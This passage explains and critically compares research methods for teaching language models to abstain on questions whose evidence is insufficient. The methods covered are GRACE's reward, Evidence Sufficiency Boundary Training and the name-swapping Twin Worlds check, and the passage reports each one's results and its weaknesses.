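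Suppose the Harlow passage lacks the revenue figure and the model writes four responses. Three quote something irrelevant and give a figure, and each earns 0.5 even if its guess is correct. The fourth states that the evidence is insufficient and earns 1.5. Training compares each reward with the group's average of 0.75, so it makes the fourth response more likely and the others less likely.

The researchers scored correct answers on answerable questions and correct abstention on unanswerable ones, before and after training. QASPER contains questions about research papers.

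| Model and test | Correct answers | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 78.8% → 74.3% | 42.2% → 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% → 91.6% | 60.8% → 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 70.6% → 70.1% | 30.7% → 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% → 88.9% | 89.2% → 44.6% |

After training, both models abstained correctly far more often on QASPER and lost few correct answers, so they had clearly become better at telling when to answer. On HotpotQA, the Qwen model improved slightly on both measures, while the Llama model went from refusing too often to answering too often. The Llama model's average across the two measures still rose, but the untrained version would have been better for an operator who mainly wanted to avoid unsupported answers.

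The reward itself leans towards answering. Let *p* be the chance that the evidence is sufficient, and *c* the extra credit that the model expects for its quotation and answer. Choosing to answer earns 0.5 + *p*(1 + *c*) on average, and abstaining earns 0.5 + (1 − *p*). Answering is therefore better whenever

*p* > 1 / (2 + *c*).

If *c* is 1, the model should answer even when the evidence has only a 34% chance of being sufficient. This low threshold may have contributed to the Llama result, although the same reward produced a large rise in abstention on QASPER. A developer could raise the threshold by giving more credit for correct abstention.

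One-sided rewards can have much worse effects. In the same comparison on HotpotQA, a Qwen3-4B model trained with the method TrustAlign abstained on 96.6% of unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 11.5% of the answerable ones. ARENA, whose reward doesn't cover missing evidence, produced an 8-billion-parameter model that correctly answered 87.8% of the answerable questions but never abstained on the unanswerable ones.

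GRACE needs training questions for which people have already marked the supporting sentences. The researchers tested it only on fairly small models and trained each one once.

#### Marking the point where evidence becomes sufficient

Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training, from *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, uses four versions of the evidence for each question. For example, a question might be "What was the 2023 revenue of the company that Ada Poe founded?"

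| Level | Evidence | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A description of Harlow's drills | Abstain |
| 1 | Harlow's 2023 revenue was $10 million. | Abstain |
| 2 | The same, plus a statement that Ada Poe founded Harlow | Answer |
| 3 | The same, plus another article that confirms both facts | Answer |

For each level *i*, the method calculates a score *s*<sub>i</sub>, which is the log probability of starting the right answer minus the log probability of abstaining. A positive score means that the model prefers to answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on the expected responses already pushes the scores in the right direction. The method adds penalties, the most important of which applies where the evidence becomes sufficient:

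max(0, *s*<sub>1</sub> + *m*) + max(0, *m* − *s*<sub>2</sub>).

This penalty is zero only if the model's score favours abstaining at level 1 and answering at level 2, each by at least a margin *m*. If *m* is 1 and the scores are 0.4 and 0.7, the penalty is 1.4 + 0.3 = 1.7, mostly because the model would answer too early. Other penalties apply if the score favours answering at level 0 or 1, if it drops too far with the redundant evidence at level 3, or if the model becomes less likely to answer ordinary questions.

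The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,400 questions from three datasets and compared the results with those of three simpler training methods on the same questions. The last column covers separate questions with insufficient evidence.

| Training | Abstained at levels 0 and 1 | Answered at level 2 | Answer stable at level 3 | Unsupported answers, separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 100% | 65.8% | 77.8% |
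| Boundary Training | 93.4% | 83.3% | 71.9% | 9.5% |
| Simple rejection token | 92.5% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 10.1% |
| Adapted R-tuning | 90.4% | 57.0% | 45.6% | 16.3% |

Boundary Training is much better than training on answers alone, but it made the model refuse 23.4% of ordinary answerable questions. The model's answers to ordinary answerable questions also overlapped less with the reference answers (F1 of 0.584, compared with 0.660).

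The researchers emphasise that the model switched from abstaining to answering at exactly the right level for 80.7% of questions, compared with 78.1% for the rejection-token method, which trains the model to produce a special token when the evidence is insufficient and uses the token's probability when generating an answer. The lead is small and comes from a single training run. The rejection-token model was nearly as good at abstaining and almost ten points better at answering when the evidence first became sufficient, so it separated the two cases better overall. This suggests that most of the benefit came from training on good and incomplete evidence for the same question, and little from the special penalties.

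### Checking an answer by changing the names

Altered evidence can also help a system decide whether to answer. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training-free method that replaces the names in the question and passages with invented ones and checks whether the model still gives the corresponding answer.

In one example, the question is what position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage says he retired in January 2023 and had spent much of his career as a winger, but it doesn't give his position in that season.

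1. The model answers the original question: "winger".
2. A program makes three copies of the question and passage, with "Elian Voss", "Orin Vael" and "Casen Drel" in place of Bale.
3. The model answers each copy. It replies "winger" once and reports that there is no information twice.
4. The program changes any invented names in the answers back to the real ones and compares the answers with the original.
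5. Only one of the three matches. This is below the threshold of 60%, so the system abstains.

Changing the names should not affect an answer that comes from the passage, but it probably will affect one that depends on what the model has memorized about Bale. After the famous name was replaced, the model detected the gap in two of the three copies.

The table shows how often GPT-5.1 abstained. The questions from HotpotQA and MIRAGE are answerable, and those from FaithEval are not.

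| Method | HotpotQA | MIRAGE | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.1% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| Check for sufficient context | 14.3% | 49.6% | 70.7% |
| Twin Worlds | 0.3% | 0.5% | 70.1% |

Twin Worlds caught almost as many unanswerable questions as the sufficiency check, with hardly any false refusals. This looks like a real improvement in telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and Llama 4 and Mistral Small showed the same pattern. But the two kinds of question come from different datasets, so the comparison isn't matched.

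Nguyen and colleagues also report slightly more correct answers on HotpotQA and MIRAGE than with direct prompting. The method can only keep or withhold an answer, so those gains must have another cause, such as a different prompt or chance.

In another test on 200 hard unanswerable questions, Twin Worlds abstained on 71%. A check for sufficient context abstained on 11%, and a method based on agreement among repeated answers abstained on 9%. The researchers had chosen questions on which those two methods favoured answering, so low scores for both were almost guaranteed. A fairer comparison is with the best of the other methods, which abstained on 31%.

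Performance fell considerably when the researchers replaced the invented names with well-known ones from Wikipedia, presumably because the model had already learned things about those names. The method also requires at least four answers for every question, and it suits questions about people, places and organisations better than calculations or procedures.

The test's main weakness is that it checks whether an answer follows from the passage, not whether the passage is sound. If a false passage names Anne Archer as the singer of a song, the copies that replace her name will identify the new singer just as clearly, and the answer will pass. The contradictory Harlow passage would probably pass too. Changing the company's name leaves both revenue figures in place, so a model that picks $10 million from page 4 is likely to pick it every time.
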